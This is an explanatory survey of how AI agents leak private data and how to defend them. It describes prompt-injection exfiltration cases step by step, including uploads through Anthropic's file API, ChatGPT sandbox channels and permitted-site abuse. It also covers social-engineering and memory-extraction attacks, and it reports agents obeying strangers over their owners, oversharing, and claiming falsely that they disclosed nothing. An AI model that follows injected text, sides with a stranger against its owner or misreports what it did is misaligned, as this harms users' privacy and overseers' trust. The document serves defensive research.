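Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes a zero-click attack that took users' chat histories from xAI's Grok. The AI Downside's *Grok Can Be Tricked Into Handing Your Chat History* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded in about 40% of roughly 20 attempts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The same article describes the stolen history as coming from the active chat, so the attack may not have reached earlier conversations. Adversa could still reproduce the leak on 19 August, eleven weeks after reporting it to xAI, which had published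 neither a patch nor an advisory.

### Permitted services that also work for the attacker

Many agents can write and run small programs in a sandbox. These programs often need to download software packages, so vendors let them connect to a short list of sites. In October 2025, Claude's default setting, which Anthropic called "package managers only", allowed connections mostly to package sites but also to Anthropic's own API.

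Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* shows how an attacker could exploit that entry. The interface's file storage service puts each file in the account whose key comes with the request. Rehberger used a malicious document to make Claude upload the user's latest chat to Rehberger's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload, as designed, because it went to a permitted address. Each file could be up to 30 MB, about as much data as an agent could leak by choosing among 26 links 50 million times.

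Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, saying it concerned model safety and was therefore out of scope. Five days later, the company said this had been a mistake and such reports were in scope. The first decision would have left the defence to the model, even though the attack worked by deceiving the model. Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts, but he eventually found a version it accepted.

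Two more attacks then used the same file service. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) reports that PromptArmor used it to steal files from Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can work with a user's files. In March, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) described how Oasis Security used it to take chat history from an ordinary Claude session with no connected accounts. The victim had to follow a link that filled in a partly invisible request, then press Enter. A redirect flaw on Anthropic's website would also have let an attacker advertise that link on Google under Anthropic's address.

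Anthropic had fixed the invisible-text flaw by the time Oasis published, but was still working on the other two. A table that dyb published after Paul's attack lists the redirect as fixed and the file service as hardened.

That table lists six attacks on Claude products, and dyb argues that vendors fix leaks one at a time while every new tool adds several possible ones. This is plausible, but dyb overstates it by counting six different channels, when at least three of the attacks used the same file service. Part of the problem was therefore easier to fix, because after Rehberger's first report Anthropic could have looked for every product that used the service.

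Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that code in OpenAI's supposedly isolated sandbox could reach the public internet, exposing messages and uploaded files. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before OpenAI fixed it.

Check Point then found a way to pass data between different users' ChatGPT sandboxes. The sandboxes obtained software packages through a shared internal service instead of the open internet. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), each sandbox could also attach information to items in that service and read what other sandboxes had attached. An attacker's session could leave a task there for a victim's session and collect the result. In one test, the result was mail from the victim's connected Gmail account.

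The victim saw a normal answer, and the only clue was a label beside it that ChatGPT recorded after reading the mail. The attacker's task ran with the victim's own permissions, so the possible loss depended on what the victim had connected to ChatGPT. Check Point also traces a later break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to the same internal service. These cases and ReLeak's escape from Microsoft's code sandbox are good reasons to test a sandbox's isolation instead of relying on its documentation.

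Other companies' lists of permitted addresses have failed for similar reasons. Willison describes an attack on the email program Superhuman, which permitted images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms. The attacker's form stored the contents of dozens of private emails. Google's programming tool Antigravity permitted requests to a public site that records them. Salesforce still permitted an address whose registration had expired, and researchers who registered it received customer data.

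In all these cases, the list controlled which site received the data but not who could read it there. As with permitted image sources, a site is unsafe if a stranger could use an account, a public page or a shared log to read what the agent sends there. A vendor's own services are especially easy to overlook, because the product needs them and its developers trust them.

### Comparing the controls

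| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening only addresses the user typed or a search returned | Addresses into which the model has written private data | Choices among search results, outside text that the software treats as the user's | Following links from one page to the next |
| Opening only addresses already known to be public | Addresses made up during the conversation | Choices among known pages | Personal or newly created pages, unless the user approves them |
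| A permitted-site list for the sandbox | Direct connections to an attacker's server | Permitted services that strangers can also use | Programs that need other sites |
| Tying a service to the user's own account | Uploads to an attacker's account on that service | Public pages and other services | Legitimate use of a second account |
| Logging addresses and arguments | Nothing by itself, but it helps the owner find a leak | Encoded data, very small leaks | Some privacy, since the log is another copy of the data |

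#### Addresses the user typed or a search returned

Since Anthropic removed the exception, web_fetch has followed the first rule in the table more strictly. An attacker can still try to get several pages into the search results and learn a little from which one Claude opens. This is much harder than putting links on a page, because the attacker doesn't control what the search engine returns.

The rule also depends on what counts as the user's text. Willison points out that many applications copy emails or documents into the user message they send to the model. An address in that material would count as one the user had typed. Developers should permit only addresses that the person entered, and exclude those in text that a link filled in.

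For Marta, the main loss is convenience. If a search returns a restaurant's home page but not its menu, Claude can't open the menu unless she pastes in its address. As a compromise, dyb suggests allowing Claude to follow links only on sites the user has named in that conversation. Claude could then explore a restaurant's site at Marta's request, but this wouldn't protect her if she named an attacker's site.

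#### Addresses already known to be public

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a less restrictive check. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that finds public web pages without access to any user's chats or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, ordinary code checks whether the crawler has recorded exactly that address. If it hasn't, ChatGPT must try another site or show the user a warning.

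The idea is that an address that was public independently of Marta's conversation is unlikely to contain her bank code. OpenAI rejected a simple list of reputable sites because many such sites have redirects that forward visitors elsewhere, and because a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

By March 2026, the check also covered OpenAI's Atlas browser and Deep Research, the mode that ShadowLeak had attacked. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail before reaching this check because the model has been trained to refuse them. Filters that look for malicious text usually miss the more developed attacks, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

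Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that the check still lets ChatGPT choose among known pages, so the owner of a site with many recorded pages could learn something from which ones it opens. Rehberger suggests keeping a copy of each page for a few minutes, or refusing to open the same address twice in a session. Either would slow a leak but not stop it. He also worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check and may leave it out of new features. That concern is reasonable, because ShadowLeak used a route that the earlier image check didn't cover. Still, he considers the new check a significant improvement.

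It also interrupts some ordinary tasks. The address of a booking page may contain the date and the number of guests, so the crawler is unlikely to have recorded it, and Marta would have to approve it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, ChatGPT also asks for confirmation of every link on sites whose owners have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them. Approval is useful when Marta can see that the address contains only a date and a number of guests, but much less useful when it contains a long code.

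Claude's rule is the safer default for an assistant with a detailed memory, because an attacker controls far fewer of the permitted addresses. OpenAI's check allows more browsing and suits research on public subjects. Developers could combine the two by letting the agent follow only a few links in each task, and only to addresses that are already public.

#### Limits on sandboxes and accounts

The simplest sandbox has no network access and has common packages preinstalled. This covers most of what Marta might need, such as adding up restaurant bills. If a program needs another package, ordinary code outside the sandbox can download it from a fixed collection. The sandbox should be able to read that collection but not write to it. Blocking writes would have closed the path between users that Check Point found.

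Where a sandbox must contact a service, Rehberger proposes letting it communicate only with the logged-in user's account. One way is to keep the user's key outside the sandbox and have ordinary code add it to each permitted request, rejecting any other key. That would have blocked the uploads in all three attacks on Anthropic's file service while leaving the service available. The restriction would cause little inconvenience, mainly to people who use separate work and private accounts. It is harder to apply to Google Forms or other outside services, because the agent's developer doesn't control how they identify accounts.

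The same principle applies to the arguments of other tools. A booking tool can accept a date, a time, a number of guests and a dietary need chosen from a list, with no free-text field where the model could write Marta's diagnosis or salary. Policy checks on labelled arguments can be more flexible, but fixed fields are easier to build and inspect.

#### Logging

A log of every address and argument is useful mainly after something has gone wrong. In Paul's attack, it would have recorded about 30 requests in a row to a site with no obvious connection to the user's question. Software could raise an alert at such a pattern, as dyb suggests, though an agent reading a long manual page by page would produce a similar one. A more specific sign was that each address was one character longer than the one before.

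The log has to record requests where they leave for the internet. A log on Marta's computer would not have recorded ShadowLeak's requests, because they started on OpenAI's servers. The agent shouldn't be able to read the log, since it may contain the data an attacker wants. Keeping a few weeks of records would be a sensible compromise.

Marta can't install most of these controls in a commercial assistant, but she can reduce what a request could reveal. If her assistant lets her turn off network access for code, as Claude does, she should keep it off unless a task needs it. When the assistant warns her about an address she can't read, she should decline to open it. She should also avoid sending the assistant to unfamiliar sites in a chat that can use her memory or mail. If she runs her own agent, she should start with no network access for code and strict limits on which web addresses the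 agent can open, adding exceptions only for tasks that fail without them.

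## Stopping leaks through messages and conversation

Marta asked her assistant to write to Tomas, so it can still send him messages when images are blocked and web requests are restricted. An agent that answers mail, fills in forms or makes plans with another agent has to send information to others to do its job. The other party can openly ask for private information instead of hiding an instruction.

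The agent may volunteer facts that nobody needs, give in to someone who lies or keeps asking, or reveal through its answers what it has stored about the user. A control that prevents one of these failures may not prevent the others.

### Oversharing in ordinary tasks

The OpenClaw agent that Staab and colleagues tested disclosed private facts during routine work, with no attacker involved. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour on live shopping sites. They gave agents 180 tasks on Amazon and eBay, each with background that mixed facts the agent needed with facts it didn't. Someone looking for glucose test strips, for example, might also have mentioned a divorce and a monthly income.

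The researchers ran each task with two agent programs and three OpenAI models, and every combination overshared. Agents revealed more by clicking than by typing. When GPT-4o shopped on Amazon through a program called Browser-Use, 905 actions such as clicks directly revealed an unneeded fact, compared with 182 pieces of typed text. If an agent selects a filter for recently divorced people, it reveals the divorce to the shop without typing anything, so a control that checks only outgoing text would miss the leak.

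Not all of these disclosures matter, because the researchers counted every unneeded fact, including a preference for Bluetooth. OpenAI has also released several generations of models since. But the problem still appears in more recent tests. *AgentTell* (September 2026), a study of browser agents built on six models, recorded 4,663 sessions in which an agent's choices revealed something private. For example, choosing one congregation's registration page revealed the user's religion. Agents avoided some of these leaks. In 88.1% of sessions involving a health provider, they entered details by hand instead of taking a route that would have revealed the user's provider.

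Memory makes oversharing more likely. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that, when nobody was attacking them, agents with memory committed more violations than agents without it, and their violation rate rose with use. In office assistants, this happened because facts from one setting turned up in another.

CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a model uses remembered facts only where they belong. Leading models at the time had violation rates of up to 69%, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). *It Takes Two* (2026) ran the same benchmark on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The violation rate, which counts every fact that has leaked in at least one task, reached about 26% after 48 tasks. Special training kept it below 5%. Developers can therefore reduce oversharing through training, but a user like Marta can't retrain a commercial assistant.

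### Giving in to a persistent or dishonest partner

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents their own email accounts and access to Discord, a group chat service. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. One researcher accused an agent of breaching privacy, claimed that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. The researcher had no authority over the agent, but it returned the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. When asked for more, it supplied the full text of nine unrelated emails.

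Another agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. But when asked for the whole email, the agent sent it, including the Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details.

Both of these agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was more suspicious and refused to arrange a meeting with its owner for a stranger, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process. The study reports individual cases, including some failed attacks, so it can't show how often such requests succeed. Both models also have successors. Still, the attacker's access was realistic, since anyone can write to an agent that answers mail.

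### Why written privacy rules fail

The obvious remedy is to give the agent strict rules about disclosure. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such rules work against an ordinary correspondent, who has about as little access as an attacker could have. The attacker can send messages, share documents and adapt each request to the agent's last answer, but can't see the agent's instructions or memory, tamper with its tools or use prompt injection.

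In one scenario, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark's former wife, Emily, tries to extract it. The agent follows rules that an earlier project refined by repeatedly pitting attacks against defences. When a request for information arrives, the agent must check who sent it, ask Mark for consent and wait for a reply from his own account. The rules were built to stop false urgency and forged consent, and only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive facts leaked when attackers used those tricks.

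But the rules apply only if the model classifies a message as a request for information. The same model must also determine from the conversation whether a reply really came from Mark. An attacker who controls much of that conversation can therefore prevent the rules from applying.

Shim and colleagues found three ways to do this. One presents the disclosure as the agent's contribution to a shared document. Another asks the agent to clean up a list of true and false claims, and the attacker learns which are true from the entries it leaves in place. This second method only works if the attacker already has some good guesses. The third splits the exchange between email and a shared page, so that the message asking for a reply contains no sign of the disclosure. With these methods, between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive facts leaked.

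An earlier, simpler version of the rules leaked less under all three attacks, with leak rates of 13.3% to 54.7%. It also let the agent complete 75.9% of harmless tasks, compared with 44.7% under the stricter version. Refining the rules against known tricks had made the agent less useful and more vulnerable to unfamiliar tricks.

### Checking each message as it leaves

Shim and colleagues' own defence, FlowSeal, doesn't depend on the agent recognising an attack. It works in four steps:

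1. Before the agent starts work, the software registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it.
2. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, ordinary code stops the tool call and reads the recipient and the content from its arguments.
3. If the owner has approved the recipient, the code lets the call through. If the owner has banned the recipient, the code blocks it.
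4. For anyone else, the code sends the proposed text to a separate language model, along with the records that this recipient may not see. The model answers only whether the text reveals anything from those records. If it does, the code blocks the call, and the agent can rewrite the text or ask the owner for consent.

The recipient check is deterministic, so the same recipient and permissions always produce the same result, whatever anyone has said to the agent. The content check is not deterministic because it relies on a second model's judgment. But the code always calls this model when it is needed, and the model never sees the conversation, so an attacker can influence it only through the text the agent proposes to send. Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the second model makes a mistake.

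The table gives the share of sensitive facts that leaked when the agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Attack | Strict written rules | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| False urgency and forged consent | 1.9% to 3.0% | 0% to 0.3% |
| Contribution to a shared document | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Cleaning up a list | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request and disclosure in separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The researchers repeated the shared-document attack with two other models running the agent. Under the written rules, 59.2% of the facts leaked with GPT-4.1 mini and 61.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With FlowSeal, 1.9% and 0.6% leaked. None of the three models tested is a leading model today, and a newer one might detect more of these attacks. FlowSeal's results should vary less between models because it doesn't rely on the agent's judgment.

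These results depend on the second model. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that allowed everything, leakage from the shared-document attack rose to 24.9%. A rule that blocked everything kept leakage at 1.3%, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks.

FlowSeal also worked in a small test with real Gmail accounts and pages in Notion, a service for shared documents. The list attack extracted 34.7% of the facts from an agent protected by PrivacyChecker, which uses a model to advise on each disclosure but can't block it. With FlowSeal, the attack extracted none. However, the test counted only facts that appeared word for word, and the researchers say FlowSeal fails mainly on paraphrases.

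FlowSeal's biggest drawback is that agents using it often fail to share private information when they should. They completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, but none of those required sensitive information. In another test, the requests were legitimate and the owner agreed whenever the agent asked. Agents with FlowSeal passed on only 32.7% of the facts they should have shared, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under other defences, mainly because they asked for consent less often. This result matters more for Marta than the one on harmless tasks, because her dinner can't happen unless some of her private information reaches Tomas and the restaurant. With FlowSeal, each run costs only 1.7 US cents more and takes 37% longer.

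### Extracting stored memories by asking

Some attackers want everything in an agent's memory rather than one particular fact. In most earlier attacks of this kind, according to *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker signed up as an ordinary user of a service that kept everyone's memories in one store, then asked questions that made the agent retrieve other people's records. *ADAM* improves on this by estimating what the memory contains and choosing each question to reveal as much as possible. In its best result, the attack success rate was 100%.

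Such attacks are realistic only if the attacker can question an agent whose memory contains someone else's data. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic now keep each user's memories separate, which prevents one customer from retrieving another's. This separation doesn't help if a user adds their assistant to a group chat, because the assistant then reads that user's memories while answering other people.

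Gao and colleagues show that separate stores aren't enough even when nobody else can talk to the agent. Their attacker supplies a tool that the victim's agent uses. The tool's responses contain injected instructions that make the agent look up memories and include them as arguments in its next calls to the tool. On agents running GPT-5 mini, the attack extracted 80.0% of the stored records when users triggered the tool without limit, and 47.0% when they triggered it 20 times.

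This attacker needs more access than Emily did, because the victim has to install the tool. The attack is still plausible, since suppliers can change what a tool does after people install it. The 80.0% figure is an upper bound for tools that people use only occasionally.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that infers private information from an agent's choices, without asking about the user. The attacker sends ordinary requests that leave something open, such as the type of food, and looks at what the agent chooses. If it picks vegetarian restaurants, the attacker makes a different request, perhaps for catering, to see whether the pattern continues. Marta's assistant could reveal her low-salt diet this way without mentioning it.

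The researchers measured success with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the attacker's claims that are correct with the share of stored facts the attacker found. With up to 16 follow-up requests, their attack scored 0.619 across four benchmarks, while the best existing method scored 0.100. On commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, it scored 0.500 with at most three requests. In all 25 OpenClaw cases they selected, the agent's first answer already reflected the stored preference.

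The commercial and OpenClaw tests included only facts that the systems were known to have kept, so the results don't show how much of a whole profile an attacker would recover. The attacker's access is realistic, because any colleague or business that deals with the agent could send such requests. The requests themselves are less realistic. One asked for lesser-known places to visit in Iceland, which would be an odd thing for a restaurant to ask Marta's assistant.

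### Other agents and shared assistants

If Tomas also has an assistant, the two assistants may arrange the dinner between themselves. There is little evidence on how much agents reveal when they negotiate. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious agent asks every other agent in its group, one after another, for its stored memories. The malicious agent can still do its share of the work correctly, so the users may see nothing wrong with the result. FlowSeal's highest leak rate, 3.3%, came from 571 cases that Shim and colleagues adapted from a benchmark of conversations between agents. Marta's assistant should therefore give another agent the same trust it would give the person that agent represents.

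An assistant that serves a family or a team has to keep its users' secrets from one another. *PiSAs* (2026) tested this with several families of models. OpenAI's models committed the fewest violations and Kimi's the most, and the rates varied considerably between tasks. Choosing a better model helps, but it is safer for the software to check who will see an answer before it loads any memories. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes such a check that works with any model.

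### Giving the agent only what the task needs

An agent can't disclose a fact it doesn't have, so some defences remove information before an outside service can receive it. Shim and colleagues list AirGapAgent, a 2024 design, among these defences. Later results suggest that removing information can also make agents more useful. When Roh and colleagues removed all unneeded facts before the agent started, the success rate with Browser-Use rose by 6.7 to 17.9 percentage points in five of six settings and fell by 3.3 points in the other.

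In a small test with 13 made-up shoppers, telling the agent to ignore irrelevant facts increased disclosures from 58.9 to 86.0 per 100 actions. The researchers suggest that the instruction drew the model's attention to those facts.

For Marta's dinner, one program could read her calendar and list her free evenings. A separate model, given only that list and the restaurant's name, could then write to Tomas. That model couldn't reveal the job interview, however cleverly Tomas asked about Thursday.

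The software should decide what the task needs from Marta's request alone, before it reads anything from Tomas. Otherwise Tomas could persuade the assistant that arranging a dinner requires her whole calendar. This restriction makes the assistant less flexible. If Tomas suggests lunch instead, the assistant has to ask Marta or start again with different data. The software will also select data less accurately than in Roh and colleagues' test, where people had labelled the unneeded facts in advance and checked that they had been removed.

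Even so, this should be the first control for any task that involves writing to other people, because it works whether the agent is careless or has been deceived. It can't protect information the task needs. For example, if the agent sends Tomas a list of Marta's free evenings, he can work out which evenings she is busy.

### Approving recipients and messages

Code can easily enforce a list of approved recipients. Such a list would have stopped the leak of 124 emails, and it would catch an outsider added to an invitation because of a poisoned memory. The list should identify people by their verified accounts, because Shapira and colleagues found that agents could mistake an impostor for their owner. For a shared document, the code has to check everyone who can open it.

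But approving a person is too broad, so Marta needs to approve particular facts for particular people. FlowSeal doesn't inspect messages to recipients its owners have marked as trusted, so it has the same weakness if they use it carelessly.

Another option is to show Marta each message before it goes out. She would probably notice her diagnosis in a calendar invitation. Ordinary code should build this preview from the recipients, full text and any attachments in the tool call, because the agent's own account of what it disclosed is unreliable. In 34.5% of the leaking sessions in *AgentTell*, the agent said in its final answer that it had disclosed no personal details. Approval works poorly for leaks that aren't in the text. If the agent deletes three false entries from a shared list, Marta sees a harmless correction, but others who see the list can infer that the remaining entries are true.

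It is unclear how often people would approve such messages without reading them. Motwani's user was simulated, and the owner in Shim and colleagues' tests was a program that either ignored or granted requests for consent. OpenAI's concern about showing too many warnings is a design judgment rather than a measurement. Developers therefore shouldn't count on approval as the only barrier.

People may read approval requests more carefully if the assistant asks less often. The assistant could send a message without asking if the message contains only facts that Marta has already approved for that recipient. It would ask when a new person or a new kind of fact appears, and highlight that part of the text. It should offer no approval button for her bank code, since nobody should receive it.

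### Limiting repeated questions

Limiting how often someone can question the agent helps most against attacks that collect many records. In Gao and colleagues' tests, restricting the attacker to 20 triggers reduced the share of extracted records from 80.0% to 47.0%. But one request was enough to obtain the list of 124 emails, so the software should also limit how much a single answer can contain. It should count a person's requests across mail, chat and shared documents together. Someone with several accounts could still get around the limit on requests.

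Counting requests does little against attackers who learn from the agent's choices, because which questions they ask matters more than how many. Li and colleagues needed at most three requests on the commercial services. In their benchmark tests, about 15 follow-ups in a fixed order scored 0.281, while the same number chosen in response to earlier answers scored 0.651.

Checking each answer separately isn't enough either. After 16 follow-ups, an attacker facing PrivacyChecker still achieved about 65% of its score with no defence. With a check based on how the other party might use each answer, the figure was about 90%. Li and colleagues also built a defence that compares the agent's choice with the one it would have made without knowing the user, and withholds answers that reveal too much. This lowered the figure to roughly 38%, but the agent performed its tasks worse on all four benchmarks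 than it did with the check on how answers might be used.

This trade-off is hard to avoid, because the same choices that reveal Marta's diet get her a meal she can eat. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant use what it remembers about her for requests she makes herself, and have it answer other people's open questions without that information. Tomas will still see which restaurant it picks for the dinner, but he can't learn more by asking it to plan five more dinners.

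## Choosing which capabilities to withhold

Closing outbound channels one at a time protects Marta only if somebody has found them all. An easier approach is to decide before each session which capability to withhold. If no session combines private data, untrusted content and an open outbound channel, Willison's three conditions for theft are never all met at once. This approach doesn't require a better model and needs little new software, but it makes the assistant less convenient.

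### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. Until research can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. If a task needs all three properties and the agent can't start again with an empty context window, a person must supervise the agent, or its actions must be checked in another reliable way.

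Property C covers more than outbound channels. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed this because his own three conditions dealt only with data theft. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration of a different harm, in which a user asked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the inbox and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive, although no attacker received any private data.

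Meta describes three ways to protect an email assistant. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, work without sensitive data, or have a person check each draft unless it is going to a trusted recipient. Marta's assistant has to read her calendar and replies from other people, so the last option suits her best. Like any list of approved recipients, though, it wouldn't stop the assistant from oversharing with Tomas.

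An agent can also swap one property for another during a session. In Meta's example, the agent browses the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An injected instruction may still be in the context window, but the agent can no longer send private data out.

### Harm that two properties still allow

Meta's original diagram labelled the combination of A and C as safe. Willison soon objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without access to private data. One of the rule's authors agreed that the label was misleading, and Meta changed it to "lower risk". The author also explained that B covers every sensitive system, not just private data. A browser agent that can pay with Marta's saved card therefore has property B, even if it can't read her letters.

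The other two pairs carry risks too. An agent with A and B can't send anything out, but a malicious page can still make it give Marta false advice, such as that a dish is low in salt. An agent with B and C reads nothing from attackers, but it can still overshare by mistake, as Staab and colleagues found when they tested an OpenClaw agent. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other precautions.

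Long-term memory also complicates the rule, which applies to single sessions. A session that loads a poisoned memory has processed untrusted content, even if it never opened a web page. Developers should therefore count saving a memory as changing state, and treat a new session as fresh only if it loads no memories that came from untrusted content.

David C recommends a simpler principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After opening a stranger's email, Marta's assistant could do only what the stranger is allowed to do, so it couldn't read her mailbox. The rule is easy to understand but strict. Once the assistant had read Tomas's reply, it could no longer open her calendar to check the evening he suggested.

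### Six designs and what they forbid

Developers can handle tasks that need all three properties by dividing the work between parts with different permissions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

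| Design | What it forbids | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model may not read the results of its actions, and may choose only from a fixed list | Very little through outside content |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent may not add or change actions after reading outside text | Change the contents of a planned action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document may not use harmful tools or affect how other models read the rest | Get its own document misjudged |
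| Dual LLM | The model with tools may not read outside text, and the model that reads it may not use tools | Corrupt the data that the first model handles unseen |
| Code-then-execute | The agent may not depart from a program it wrote before reading outside text | Corrupt the data the program processes |
| Context-minimisation | The model may not see the user's request when it writes the final answer | Influence the earlier steps |

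The last design protects against instructions in the user's own request. This matters to Marta mainly when she pastes in text from elsewhere or follows a link that fills in a request.

In the dual LLM design, one model receives Marta's request and plans the work. If it needs an email address from a stranger's message, it calls a second model to find the address. Ordinary code stores the result and gives the first model only a placeholder. When the first model issues a command to send mail to that placeholder, the code fills in the real address. An instruction hidden in the message therefore never reaches the model that can send mail. The attacker could still make the second model pick the wrong address, so the code should also check the recipient.

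Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply their designs to ten kinds of agent, including an email and calendar assistant. They think such an assistant would lose little usefulness with a fixed plan, because outside text should rarely decide which actions it takes. But a fixed plan doesn't protect the contents of those actions. If Marta asked the assistant to reply to an attacker's email, a hidden instruction could make it look for sensitive information and encode it in the reply, where she might not see it.

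For a booking assistant, they suggest giving the agent the user's available times without the descriptions of calendar events. A stranger can then no longer get text to the model through an invitation's description. This would also keep Marta's job interview out of the context window.

The researchers conclude that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as agents and their defences depend on current language models, so they recommend building agents for particular applications. This is hard to apply to a personal agent, which is useful because it can do many different things. A developer can still give it separate, fixed procedures for common jobs, such as arranging a dinner, and require closer supervision for everything else.

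### AgentSys

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, tried to isolate outside text without making the agent settle its whole plan in advance. Text that enters the context window normally stays there, so the model reads an injected instruction again at every later step. In their tests of an unprotected agent on tasks with four tool calls, injections succeeded 60.53% of the time when they arrived in the first round and 5.88% in the third.

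AgentSys keeps this text away from the main agent in four steps:

1. Before the main agent calls a tool, it lists the pieces of information it wants back, such as a name and an email address.
2. The tool's output goes to a temporary worker agent. The worker sees the output, the list and a short record of tool calls, but not the user's request or the main agent's conversation.
3. If the worker tries to use a tool that sends or changes something, a separate model compares the call with the user's request. This model doesn't see the tool's output. If it refuses the call, another model removes anything that looks like an instruction from the output, and the worker tries again. The software limits the number of attempts.
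4. The worker returns the requested information in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Ordinary code checks the format, and only this result reaches the main agent.

The researchers tested AgentSys on AgentDojo, a benchmark with banking, travel, office and workplace chat tasks. The table shows results with GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, several model generations ago. Utility is the share of the user's tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking.

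| Version | Attack success rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.66% | 63.54% |
| AgentSys's checks without isolation | 8.62% | 62.49% |
| Isolation without the checks | 2.19% | 56.10% |
| Complete AgentSys | 0.78% | 64.36% |
| CaMeL, a stricter system | 0.00% | 29.97% |

Isolation provided most of the protection, and the checks let the agent complete the tasks that isolation alone had made it fail. Wen and colleagues also tried attacks designed with knowledge of AgentSys. Averaged over the four kinds of task, handwritten attacks succeeded 1.43% of the time, and attacks that a language model repeatedly refined succeeded 2.06% of the time. In banking, the refined attacks succeeded 6.94% of the time, a high rate for an agent that can move money. AgentSys used about four times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

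The main weakness is that a text field can contain an instruction. For example, a restaurant's "name" could include a sentence addressed to the assistant, and AgentSys doesn't check the main agent's own tool calls. The code also checks that the worker's answer is valid JSON, but not that it contains only the requested fields. Where the task allows, developers can make the design stricter by limiting answers to fixed fields, like those of the booking tool described earlier.

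### Restrictions in current products

Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, closes many outbound channels at once. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had limited it to ChatGPT Enterprise and similar plans. By June, OpenAI was extending it to personal accounts, including free ones, as Willison (2026) noted with approval. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current documentation, lists these effects:

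| Capability | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | None from the web, and answers may not display any |
| Deep Research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't give it network access |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off |
| Connected apps on personal accounts | No live access or changes that conflict with the mode's protections |
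| Memory and file uploads | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Unchanged |

These restrictions cover several routes that researchers have used to steal data, including displayed images and the Deep Research mode that ShadowLeak attacked. A stored page or an uploaded file can still contain an injection, so OpenAI warns that an attack can still make an answer wrong, and it doesn't guarantee that no data will leak.

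Memory may be a gap in Lockdown Mode. An injected instruction in an uploaded file might get ChatGPT to save a false memory while the mode is on, and that memory could take effect in a chat where the user has turned the mode off. Anyone who uses Lockdown Mode for sensitive work should consider switching memory off as well.

In company accounts, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable connected apps, so administrators must choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises them to let an app make changes only if they can confirm that an attacker wouldn't see the result, even if they trust the app. For example, an attacker could read private data that an app posted in a comment on a public page.

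Marta couldn't arrange her dinner in Lockdown Mode, because ChatGPT couldn't work with her live calendar or write to Tomas. The mode would suit a chat about the clinic's letter, which she could upload herself. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* also announced warning labels for some riskier features. The labels may help her decide what to switch on, but they don't restrict anything.

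For a browser agent, the most useful restriction is on the accounts it can use. In December 2025, OpenAI advised Atlas users to run the agent logged out when a task doesn't need their accounts, and otherwise to limit which sites they sign in to. In Chrome and similar browsers, Marta can create a separate profile with its own cookies, so an agent that works only in that profile can't use the logins in her usual one. The separate profile doesn't protect her email if the assistant also has a direct connection to her mailbox.

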